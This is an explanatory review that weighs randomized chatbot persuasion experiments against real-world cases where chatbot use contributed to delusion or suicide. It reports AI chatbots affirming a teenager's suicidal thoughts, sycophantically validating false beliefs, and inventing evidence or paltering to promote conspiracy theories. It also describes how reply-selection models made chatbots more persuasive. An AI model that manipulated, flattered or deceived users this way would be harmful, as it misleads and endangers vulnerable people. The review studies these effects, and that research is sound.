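# Controlled AI persuasion experiments compared with real-world chatbot crisis cases

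## The two bodies of evidence and how their results are measured

Evidence about how conversations with AI chatbots change what people believe and do comes mainly from persuasion experiments and crisis cases. In a persuasion experiment, researchers randomly assign people to a chatbot that tries to change their view or to a control, and then compare the groups. A crisis case is a reported instance of delusion, self-harm, suicide or violence to which the person's chatbot use contributed, according to a relative, a doctor or a court filing.

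In the autumn of 2026, for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had several hundred American voters each hold one conversation with a chatbot that argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. Afterwards, these voters' opinions differed by about half a point on a five-point scale from those of a comparison group that had chatted about the autumn season.

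Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued its maker, OpenAI, alleging that over months of conversation the chatbot had affirmed his suicidal thoughts and drawn him away from his family. OpenAI has denied responsibility.

A shift of half a point on a survey scale would not lead anyone to predict outcomes like those in the crisis cases. Either the experiments miss something that happens in ordinary use, or the crisis cases have causes other than the chatbot, or both. Working out which is true requires defining some terms and looking carefully at what each kind of evidence measures.

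### Persuasion, manipulation and validation

Persuasion is the attempt to change what somebody thinks, feels or intends by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons. A chatbot that wins an argument about taxes with an invented statistic manipulates its user, but winning with a real one is not manipulation, even if the user's opinion changes by the same amount. We therefore cannot tell from a measured change of opinion alone whether manipulation took place.

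A chatbot can also influence people by arguing against what they already believe, as the basic-income chatbot did. This is called counter-attitudinal persuasion. Another form of influence is validation, which means affirming a belief, feeling or plan that the user brought to the conversation. Validation is often harmless and sometimes kind, as when a chatbot tells a grieving person that grief is normal. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It makes validation a problem when the belief is false or the plan is dangerous.

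Attitude scales can record a large drop in a strongly held belief but only a small rise. Someone who starts at 95 on a scale from 0 to 100 can fall a long way after hearing arguments against the belief, but can rise only five points after having it validated. If that person goes from fairly sure to completely certain and then acts on the belief, the scale will show almost no change.

### Random assignment and the average treatment effect

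Comparing heavy chatbot users with light users does not reliably show how chatbots affect people, because of self-selection. People choose whether to talk to chatbots, how much and about what, so heavy users differ from light users from the start. For example, lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so a researcher who found that heavy users were lonelier could not tell whether the chatbot use caused the loneliness or the loneliness caused the use.

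This problem reversed a finding in research on political advertising. Iyengar (2008), in *Experimental Designs for Political Communication Research*, recounts that attack advertisements discouraged voting in experiments, while surveys that asked people which advertisements they remembered found the opposite. Likely voters take more interest in campaigns and so recall more of the advertising. When analysts of the survey data accounted for the possibility that intending to vote affected recall, the survey result reversed and agreed with the experiments.

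Random assignment prevents self-selection because a computer assigns people to the persuasive chatbot instead of letting them choose it. The groups therefore start out alike on average in age, opinions, loneliness and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. Any later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the assignment.

Two answers are possible for each participant: the one they would give after the persuasive conversation and the one they would give after the control conversation. The gap between these answers is the effect on that person. Nobody can observe it, because each person lives through only one of the two. But the average of these gaps can be estimated by a subtraction:

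average treatment effect = mean outcome of people assigned to the treatment − mean outcome of people assigned to the control

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments on political issues that share a common procedure. Participants read a consent form explaining that they might talk with an AI model, and a computer then assigned each of them one political issue. They answered three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their attitude in writing. The treatment was either a conversation with an AI model or a fixed message written by one. Immediately afterwards, participants answered the same three questions again. The researchers also randomized features of the treatment, such as which model participants got and whether it had their personal data, so that they could compare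 versions.

### Scale points, standard deviations and percentage points

A raw shift in points is hard to compare across studies, because one may use a five-point scale and another a hundred-point scale. Researchers therefore often divide the shift by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how far answers typically fall from the mean, to get an SD effect.

The basic-income conversation can serve as a worked example. Velez and colleagues report its effect as 0.49 points on the five-point scale and also as 0.36 SD, which implies that one SD was about 1.36 points. The scale runs from 1 to 5, a range of four points, so stretching it to run from 0 to 100 makes every original point worth 25. The shift becomes about 12 points and the SD about 34:

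12.25 ÷ 34 ≈ 0.36 SD

On a question where people disagree less, with an SD of 20, the same 12 points would be 0.61 SD. An effect measured in SDs therefore depends on both how far people moved and how much they disagreed beforehand.

A participant who shifted by exactly the average amount would go, for example, from 60 to 48 on the hundred-point scale, from mild support to something like indifference. If answers followed a bell curve and one person were drawn at random from each group, the person who had talked with the persuasive chatbot would lean further toward its side about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. This effect is large by the standards of political persuasion, but the two groups still mostly overlap. Trials of chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, which the next section covers, show an average effect of 0.45 SD.

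However, no participant may have moved by exactly the average amount. The average would be 12 points if every participant moved 12 points, but also if a quarter of them moved 49 points and the rest did not move.

Studies of voting and other yes-or-no outcomes usually report percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If support for a policy rises from 40% to 61%, it has risen by 21 percentage points, but by more than half of its starting level. Velez and colleagues converted their scale results to a hypothetical vote by counting support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a vote in favor and any neutral or opposed answer as a vote against. The single conversation shifted that vote by 21 percentage points. This sounds more dramatic than half a point on a scale, partly because a mild supporter who moves only to neutral counts as a lost vote.

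The average treatment effect is least informative about rare and severe effects. Suppose a conversation moved one person in a thousand by the full hundred points and left everyone else unchanged. The average treatment effect would be a tenth of a point, or about 0.003 SD. In the basic-income experiment, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) was 0.027 SD for the single conversation, roughly nine times as large. An experiment of that size would probably include no more than one such person among those it treated, and the analysis could not distinguish that person's change from noise.

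Averaging can also hide more ordinary differences. *How does treatment self-selection affect inferences about political communication?* presents evidence that a message affects people who would choose to receive it differently from people who would choose something else. An experiment that assigns everyone at random combines both groups into one average, unless its designers also find out what each person would have chosen.

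### What a case report can and cannot establish

A case report, unlike an experiment, starts with the outcome. Someone might write one after a person dies and their family finds the chatbot conversations, or after a psychiatrist admits a patient who has spent weeks discussing a delusion with a chatbot.

A case report can establish that something happened and in what order. One authentic transcript in which a chatbot affirms a delusion refutes the claim that chatbots never do so, whatever the average in any experiment. If the messages are dated, a reader can check whether the user brought up the delusion before the chatbot did, whether the replies grew warmer or more extreme, and whether the user was already ill when the conversations began. Memory is a poor substitute for such a record. In one experiment that Iyengar describes, more than half the people who had seen a political advertisement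 could not recall it thirty minutes later. A lawsuit may quote real messages, but the plaintiffs' lawyers choose which ones, and a complaint contains allegations that a court has not yet tested.

Case reports cannot establish how often chatbot conversations lead to harm. Cases come to public attention because they ended badly, and similar conversations that ended harmlessly go unreported. Ten reports could mean ten harmed users out of a hundred who had such conversations, or out of ten million.

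A case report also cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Experimenters cannot observe both outcomes for the same person either, but they can compare groups, and a single case has no control group. Some people become delusional or suicidal without using a chatbot, and a person in the early stages of a breakdown might well start talking to one at all hours. When doctors suspect that a drug has harmed a patient, they check whether the symptoms fade when the patient stops taking it and return when the patient starts again. Similar evidence would be useful for chatbots, but it is hard to interpret when the patient stopped using the chatbot on entering a hospital and began medication the same week.

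### Hovland's comparison of experiments and surveys

Persuasion researchers have met a similar conflict before. During the Second World War, the Yale psychologist Carl Hovland (1912–1961) ran experiments for the US War Department on films meant to motivate soldiers. In 1959 he published *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change*. His colleague Irving Janis writes in the encyclopedia entry *Hovland, Carl I* that surveys gave the impression that mass communications affected very few people, while in experiments a single message influenced between a third and a half of the audience.

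Hovland argued that both results could be right because the two methods studied different situations. In experiments, soldiers or students had to sit through the whole message, whereas the people surveyed chose what to read and watch, or ignored all of it. Experimenters also tended to choose remote or unfamiliar issues, on which people had little to defend, while surveys usually dealt with issues in which people were deeply involved. In ordinary life, people also talk about a message with friends and family, which may weaken or reinforce its effect.

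The two methods also differ in timing. Experimenters usually measure opinion within minutes or hours of the message, while field researchers may wait days or weeks, by which time an effect has often faded. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) directly tested the influence of timing and a captive audience in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*. They randomly split 12,000 registered voters from one Florida county into two halves. One half was invited to a university computer lab, where the treatment group read four stories from the local newspaper on a screen. The other half stayed at home, and the treatment group among them received free Sunday copies of the newspaper containing the same stories. All participants answered the same questions at roughly the same time. The effects were significantly larger in the lab, especially on opinions closely tied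 to the stories' content, and there was some evidence that the difference shrank when the delay before measurement was similar.

Much of this carries over to chatbots, and Hovland's pattern still holds for average effects. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the issue for each participant and measured attitudes straight after the treatment. Velez and colleagues picked basic income partly because few Americans have settled views on it. They also compared their single conversation with eight weeks of ordinary use, in which a chatbot slipped in arguments about basic income when the topic arose naturally. The single conversation had about ten times the effect.

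When Hovland compared experiments with surveys, the experiments showed the larger effects. With chatbots, the most extreme outcomes come from outside the laboratory. This is partly because crisis reports select individuals by how badly things went, whereas surveys also count the many people whom a message did not affect. The average effect on a population can be close to zero even when a few people come to serious harm, so the experimental results and the crisis cases do not logically contradict each other. This does not settle why those people were harmed or whether the chatbots caused the harm.

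### Five candidate explanations

Hovland listed concrete differences between the two settings and asked how much each could explain. The same approach yields five candidate explanations here.

One difference between the two bodies of evidence is exposure dose, the amount of relevant conversation a person has had, measured in minutes, messages, sessions or weeks. In the basic-income experiment, which used a single conversation, the sentences that named the policy totaled a median of 212 words. Adam Raine's parents describe months of exchanges between him and a chatbot. If dose is what matters, longer experiments should produce larger effects.

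A user's relationship with a chatbot may matter more than the hours they spend talking to it. Participants in most experiments use an unfamiliar chatbot only once, while some users outside experiments come to treat a chatbot as a friend or partner. Relationship-seeking behavior, such as claiming to have feelings, self-disclosure and showing signs of caring, encourages that kind of bond. Because bonds take time to form, separating the effect of the relationship from the effect of time spent requires studies that vary the chatbot's manner and hold the amount of conversation fixed.

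Personalization means adapting replies to what the system knows about the user, from a profile or from memory of earlier conversations. A chatbot that remembers a user's fears and private theories could return to them in ways a stranger could not. Experimenters can test the effect of personalization by giving personal information to some chatbots but not others.

The two bodies of evidence also differ in the direction of influence. Persuasion experiments mostly measure counter-attitudinal persuasion, in which the chatbot argues against a view the user already holds, so the user has a reason to resist. In many crisis cases, the user supplies the belief or plan and the chatbot validates it. If this difference explains the crisis cases, the usual experiments have been measuring the wrong kind of influence, and studies of sycophantic chatbots should find effects that those experiments miss.

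Finally, self-selection could explain the difference in two ways, with opposite implications for blame. People already heading toward a crisis may seek out long conversations with chatbots, in which case the chatbot is involved in the crisis but didn't cause it. Or the conversations may do real harm, but only to the sort of people who choose to have them, and survey experiments include few such people.

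## Conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories

Psychologists often cite belief in conspiracy theories as a standard example of resistance to evidence. A common explanation is that these beliefs meet psychological needs, such as the wish for certainty or control, so believers ignore facts that count against them. If a chatbot could weaken these beliefs in a few minutes, it would show that short conversations can change convictions people care about, as well as opinions on unfamiliar policies such as basic income.

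*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) suggested that earlier corrections had failed because they were too generic. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two believers in the same theory may rely on different evidence. A prepared text will miss most of their points, but a language model can respond to each of them. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025), an outside reanalysis, called the approach an important methodological advance because earlier research on corrections had relied mostly on fixed materials.

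### The 2024 experiments

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible, and then the evidence that had led them to believe it. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence. Participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), with 50 meaning uncertain. The researchers excluded from the analysis anyone who had not described a genuine conspiracy theory or who rated theirs below 50.

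A computer then assigned 60% of participants to a conversation about their theory. The other 40% had a control conversation with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. The researchers told everyone they would be talking to an AI. In the treatment group, the model received the participant's theory, reasons and rating, and an instruction to persuade the participant that the theory was wrong. After three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average, participants rated the same sentence again.

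In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. The treatment group lost about 21% of its initial belief and the control group about 1%. The 20% figure usually given in news coverage is the average drop in strength of belief, not the share of believers who gave up the theory. Someone who started at 80 and dropped by 20% would end at 64, still leaning toward the theory. But after the conversation, 27% of the treatment group rated their theory below 50, compared with 2% of the control group.

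The researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. The effects of persuasive messages don't usually last this long. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their starting belief, a difference of 12.7 points would remain.

The conversations also reduced belief in conspiracy theories that they had not addressed. Participants in the first experiment rated their belief in 15 popular conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Average belief fell by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Most of the decrease remained two months later.

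Reading a list of conspiracy theories might have prompted people to name one they did not really believe. The researchers therefore dropped the list from a second experiment, which 2,286 Americans completed, and found a difference of 12.3 points between the groups. Treated participants also reported being more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue against people who believed it. Their intention to join a protest in support of the theory fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. Few participants had intended to protest before the experiment, so there was little room for a decrease.

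Beliefs that mattered more to people were harder to change. Among participants who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their worldview, the effect was 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4).

### How large the effect is

These effects, 1.15 standard deviations (SD) in the first experiment and 0.79 SD in the second, are very large for persuasion research. Costello and colleagues compare them with those in *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 273 effects from 56 samples, in which other methods had an average effect of 0.16 SD. Many of those methods had a different goal, such as making people resistant to conspiracy theories in general.

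Leaving out everyone who started below 50 also inflates the SD figures, because the remaining ratings were close together. If 12.3 points equals 0.79 SD, one SD was about 16 points, less than half the SD for opinions on basic income. The chatbot in the second experiment moved ratings by about as many points as the basic-income chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested, but its effect in SDs was more than twice as large.

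Across nine trials in the AI Trials Observatory, a November 2026 review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg, debunking conversations had an average effect of 0.45 SD. This is well below both of the 2024 figures, but still large compared with other ways of reducing conspiracy belief.

### The expression of concern and the correction

In June 2026, *Science* issued an expression of concern about the 2024 article it had published. Such a notice alerts readers to possible problems while a journal evaluates them. Phelan summarized the problems for the journal's publisher in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The authors had learned that readers would find it hard to reproduce some of the article's values from the public dataset. They investigated and found that the manuscript and the analysis code used different criteria to screen participants. An error in merging code had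 also added extraneous rows to the public data.

The authors sent the journal a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. Costello said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that none of the findings or conclusions would change.

On September 29, 2026, Costello and colleagues deposited corrected data in the Dryad archive. The original article counted 2,190 believers. The corrected primary analyses include 2,044 people who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. Screening now leaves 748 people in the first experiment, down from 774, and 1,346 in the second. The analysis of protest intentions now uses only one of the second experiment's two survey waves. The main results are unchanged, with belief falling by about 20% and the reduction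 still present after two months. The detailed figures above come from the original analysis, so their corrected values may differ somewhat.

A net loss of 146 people, less than 7% of the sample, is unlikely to explain a difference of 12 to 17 points between randomly assigned groups. But new experiments are a stronger check than reanalyzing the same data. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who was not an author of the article, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced its results in two independent experiments.

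### Which part of the conversation changes minds

A debunking conversation could reduce belief for reasons other than the evidence it presents. The chatbot is polite and patient, it responds to what the person wrote, and people may think of a machine as neutral. *Just the facts* describes an experiment that tested some of these factors separately by giving 1,297 participants one of eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4. Belief fell in most versions, and the effect disappeared only when the model offered no counterevidence.

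Another experiment, with 955 participants, tested whether the effect depends on people thinking they are talking to an AI. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the conversations also reduced belief when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. People do not seem to need special trust in AI to be persuaded this way, although Costello and colleagues found larger effects among participants who trusted AI more.

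Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, compared two ways of tailoring a chatbot's argument in an experiment with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. One chatbot tailored its information to the participant's specific claim, and another also appealed to the participant's values. Both reduced belief more than either a control conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong. The researchers found no significant difference between the two chatbots. Belief fell most among the people who had been surest of the fraud, though their belief also started higher and so could fall further.

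Researchers have found that conversations with AI reduce belief in both old and new conspiracy theories. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested ideas that have been central to anti-Jewish prejudice for centuries. Their experiment had 1,224 participants, and conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced belief in these ideas. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 American adults in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when theories about the shooting were only beginning to spread. Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that such work aims to counter theories before they become entrenched.

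Costello, Pennycook and Rand helped write both the election study and the antisemitism study, so neither is as independent a check as Nyhan's experiments. Still, the effect has appeared with several models and many kinds of conspiracy theory. The mechanism studies suggest that it depends on what the chatbot presents as evidence and doesn't require a personal bond. A bond could still strengthen the effect, but these studies can't rule that out because a conversation of a few minutes leaves little time to form one.

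### Chatbots that promote conspiracy theories

In the debunking experiments, the chatbot usually argued for the true side. A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from conversations in the 2024 experiments and rated 127 true and one misleading. The results could therefore mean that people give up false beliefs when they hear good evidence, or that a fluent chatbot with a detailed answer to everything can persuade people of almost anything. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need to have a chatbot argue for the false side as well.

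*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. The first three, with 2,724 participants, had already appeared in January 2026 in an earlier version, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, then talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Participants started near the middle of the belief scale, at 55 on average in the first experiment, so their belief had almost as much room to rise as to fall. An automated fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories false.

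There was no control conversation, because belief had barely changed in the control groups of earlier experiments. The results are therefore changes in belief from before the conversation to after it.

| Chatbot | Change when arguing for the theory (points) | Change when arguing against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
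| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, GPT-4o raised and lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about the same amount, unless the researchers told it to be accurate. Removing its safeguards made little difference, because the standard version promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. The fourth experiment used newer models, which the researchers explicitly allowed to invent evidence. Most of them raised and lowered belief more than GPT-4o did.

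GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, was the exception. It argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims in those conversations were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds, partly because in about 15% of those conversations the model did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it while laying out the facts. When it did comply, it still raised belief, mainly by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, a practice called paltering. Paltering counts as manipulation even though each statement is accurate, because it deceives people about what the facts show as a whole.

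In the 2026 experiments, a chatbot with false evidence changed people's beliefs about as much, on average, as one with true evidence, presumably because few people can check a dozen factual claims in the middle of a conversation. The 20% fall in conspiracy belief in the 2024 debunking experiments is therefore better evidence of how persuasive these conversations are than of how strongly people respond to the truth. However, participants in the 2024 experiments believed their theories, while those in the 2026 experiments were unsure. Nobody has shown that a chatbot could talk a committed skeptic into a conspiracy theory as easily as it talks a believer partly out of one.

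Debunking had some advantages over promoting conspiracy theories that the average effects don't show. In the first of the 2026 experiments, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the fourth, participants also drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. Chatbots that promoted theories had much less effect on posting, even when they changed what people believed. The researchers suggest that people are more cautious about what they say in public, where sharing something false could damage their reputation.

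Participants' opinions of the chatbots were less consistent. In the first two experiments, people rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it. Costello and colleagues suggest this was because the first chatbot affirmed an idea participants already found partly credible. But when they pooled all four experiments and counted only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, the chatbots that argued against the theory got better ratings.

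### What the experiments imply about crisis cases

In the debunking experiments, less than ten minutes of conversation with a chatbot weakened beliefs that people already held, and the change lasted for at least two months. This makes it hard to doubt the crisis cases on the grounds that text from a chatbot could not change a serious belief. The 2026 experiments showed that a chatbot can also push people toward false beliefs, and that some models will do so on request.

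One participant's conversation resembles the early part of a crisis case. The participant began 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. Standard GPT-4o, instructed to argue for the theory, endorsed it and gave invented evidence. The participant began to write about standing up to people in power, and ended the conversation 99% confident. In a second conversation, the chatbot corrected the false claims, and the participant's confidence dropped to 10%.

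Delusions typically persist in the face of contrary evidence, so a belief that goes from 49 to 99 to 10 in a single sitting is not held the way a delusion is. Correction also lowered other participants' belief, in the first of the 2026 experiments to about 6 points below where it had started. The researchers gave the correction right after the conversation because leaving people misinformed would have been wrong. Nobody knows, therefore, whether a conspiracy belief induced by a chatbot would last for two months, as the effects of debunking do.

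The participants were also unlike most people in crisis cases. They were American adults taking a paid survey, and those in the 2024 experiments had passed a check that they could write coherently. Costello, Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that the conversations might not work on more entrenched believers, such as people active in conspiracy groups. The effect was much smaller for beliefs of the highest importance, which gives some support to that worry. A person who has built months of their life around an idea may be harder to talk out of it than a survey participant.

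The main outcome in all these experiments is a number that participants chose on a scale. They might choose a lower number to please the researchers, although that would not easily explain why the effect lasted for two months. A bigger problem is that changes in stated belief need not lead to changes in behavior. Even within one survey, promotion had only a weak effect on people's willingness to post. Some believers do act, however. Uko recalls that in 2020 the theory that 5G phone towers were spreading the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks on telecommunications equipment. Most people who believed the theory presumably did not set fires, and an experiment that measured only their confidence in it could not have identified those who would.

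## Political persuasion and online debate experiments

The largest experiments on chatbot persuasion concern politics. They have tens of thousands of participants, enough to measure how much more persuasive a chatbot becomes when it is larger, better trained or better informed about its user. Some newer experiments also recorded what people did after the conversation, such as signing a petition or donating money.

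### How far a nine-minute conversation moves opinions

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and their colleagues had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models ranged from small ones that can run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

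In the average version of the treatment, opinions ended 9.4 points closer to the chatbot's position than in the control group, on a 0-to-100 scale. Among people who initially disagreed with that position, the difference was 15.2 points.

About two thirds of this effect doesn't require a conversation. A fixed 200-word message written by GPT-4o, which takes a minute to read, moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a nine-minute conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. The figures for GPT-4.5 were 6.9 and 3.6 points.

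A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. This effect on political opinions faded much more than the effect of debunking conversations on conspiracy beliefs.

### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

The researchers varied several features of the chatbots and estimated what each contributed.

| Change to the chatbot | Gain (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
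|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in the initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

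A model's size matters less for persuasion than its post-training, the stage when developers shape how it responds, after it has learned from large amounts of text. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. The gap between them in persuasiveness is larger than the 3.2-point gain the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

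The researchers also tried post-training models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment did not reliably make it more persuasive. Using a second model to choose the chatbot's replies did work. This second model was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This method made a small open model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so people without access to the largest systems can build an effective persuader. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

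Prompts, the instructions given to the model, raised its persuasiveness by as much as 27%. The researchers compared a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible with seven strategies from the psychology of persuasion. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Two strategies did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which a persuader draws out the listener's experiences and listens without judging.

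### The number of claims and their accuracy

The researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation to find out why some versions persuaded better. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect among all the versions and 75% among the commercial models. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts.

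Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, judged 81% of all claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other prompts to 62% under the information prompt. GPT-4.5 showed similar drops and made more inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, which was released more than two years earlier.

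False claims don't seem to make these chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models probably make false claims because, when pressed for two dozen facts in a few minutes, they run short of true ones and make up the rest. Users are still deceived, so some of the opinion change in these experiments counts as manipulation, even though most of the models weren't told to lie.

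The researchers also estimated what a chatbot would achieve with the most persuasive combination of model, prompt, personal data and post-training. It would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

### Voters in three countries

Most voters in a presidential election have a preferred candidate, though they may never have thought about some of the 707 issues. Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change candidate preferences in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The model was instructed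 to stay respectful and factual and to tailor its arguments to the participant's stated political preferences.

Czarnek told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a hundred-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward Trump. In similar experiments with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved supporters of the opposing side by up to 10 points. David Rand, a senior author, said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that about one in ten Canadian and Polish participants and about one in 25 Americans changed the vote they said they would cast. He added that voting intentions are not the same as votes.

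The effects were even larger in Massachusetts, where the experiment was about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. This fits Hovland's observation that experimenters find large effects when they choose unfamiliar issues. By late 2024, Americans had heard a lot about Trump and Harris and probably much less about psychedelics policy.

As in the British experiments, supplying facts was among the strategies that best predicted success. About a third of the American effect remained after a month. In every country and with every model, the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones, even though they were instructed to be factual. Nature Asia notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may not carry over to real campaigns.

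### Why personal data helped in one experiment and barely in another

Using participants' personal data added only 0.4 points to the chatbots' effect in the British experiments (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.6). The data included each participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it, and in some versions also age, gender, party and other details. No method of using the data added more than one point.

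Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, reached a different result. They paired 900 Americans with either GPT-4 or another participant for a ten-minute online debate on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. A computer assigned each participant a side to defend, regardless of their beliefs. Some opponents, human and AI, received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

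The researchers compared the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent. For GPT-4 with personal data, these odds were 81% higher than for a human opponent without it. Setting ties aside, this means that GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two about 64% of the time:

1.81 ÷ (1 + 1.81) ≈ 0.64

Without personal data, GPT-4's odds of persuading an opponent were 22% higher than a human's, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Personal data did not detectably help human debaters, perhaps because they had only minutes to read it and work out how to use it.

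Chance probably explains part of the disagreement between the two results. Salvi and colleagues ran 150 debates with each type of opponent, and the confidence interval for their 81% estimate runs from 26% to 161%. The direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal data was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and a much smaller true benefit could have produced that result. The British experiments were large enough to measure a benefit of less than half a point.

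The length of the replies may explain more. Salvi and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it could make very few arguments. They found no difference in writing style between the versions with and without personal data, and suspect that GPT-4 used the data to choose which issues to raise. That choice matters a great deal when a debater can make only three or four arguments, but a chatbot that makes 25 claims will probably include the right one without knowing anything about the user.

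Many debaters were defending a position they did not hold, so their messages also revealed little about them. In an ordinary conversation, people explain what they think and why, and the chatbot can respond to that without a profile. Nobody has yet varied reply length and personal data in the same experiment, which would show how much each explanation contributes.

Other research supports the smaller estimate. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that messages customized to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the election-fraud experiment in *Dialogues on Democracy*, appealing to participants' values had no significant added effect either. A profile of the user adds little in a single conversation, but these experiments can't show how much a memory of months of conversation would add.

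In every debate condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to end up closer to the side they had been told to defend. Earlier research has also found that people's views harden when they express them. The result bears on the crisis cases because these participants had an opponent arguing against them the whole time, and a user who spends hours explaining a theory to a chatbot that agrees does not.

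### Chatbots against expert human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with more skilled persuaders than paid survey participants. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They also hired professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. A third group had done best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 ordinary participants. The top performers could win up to £1,000.

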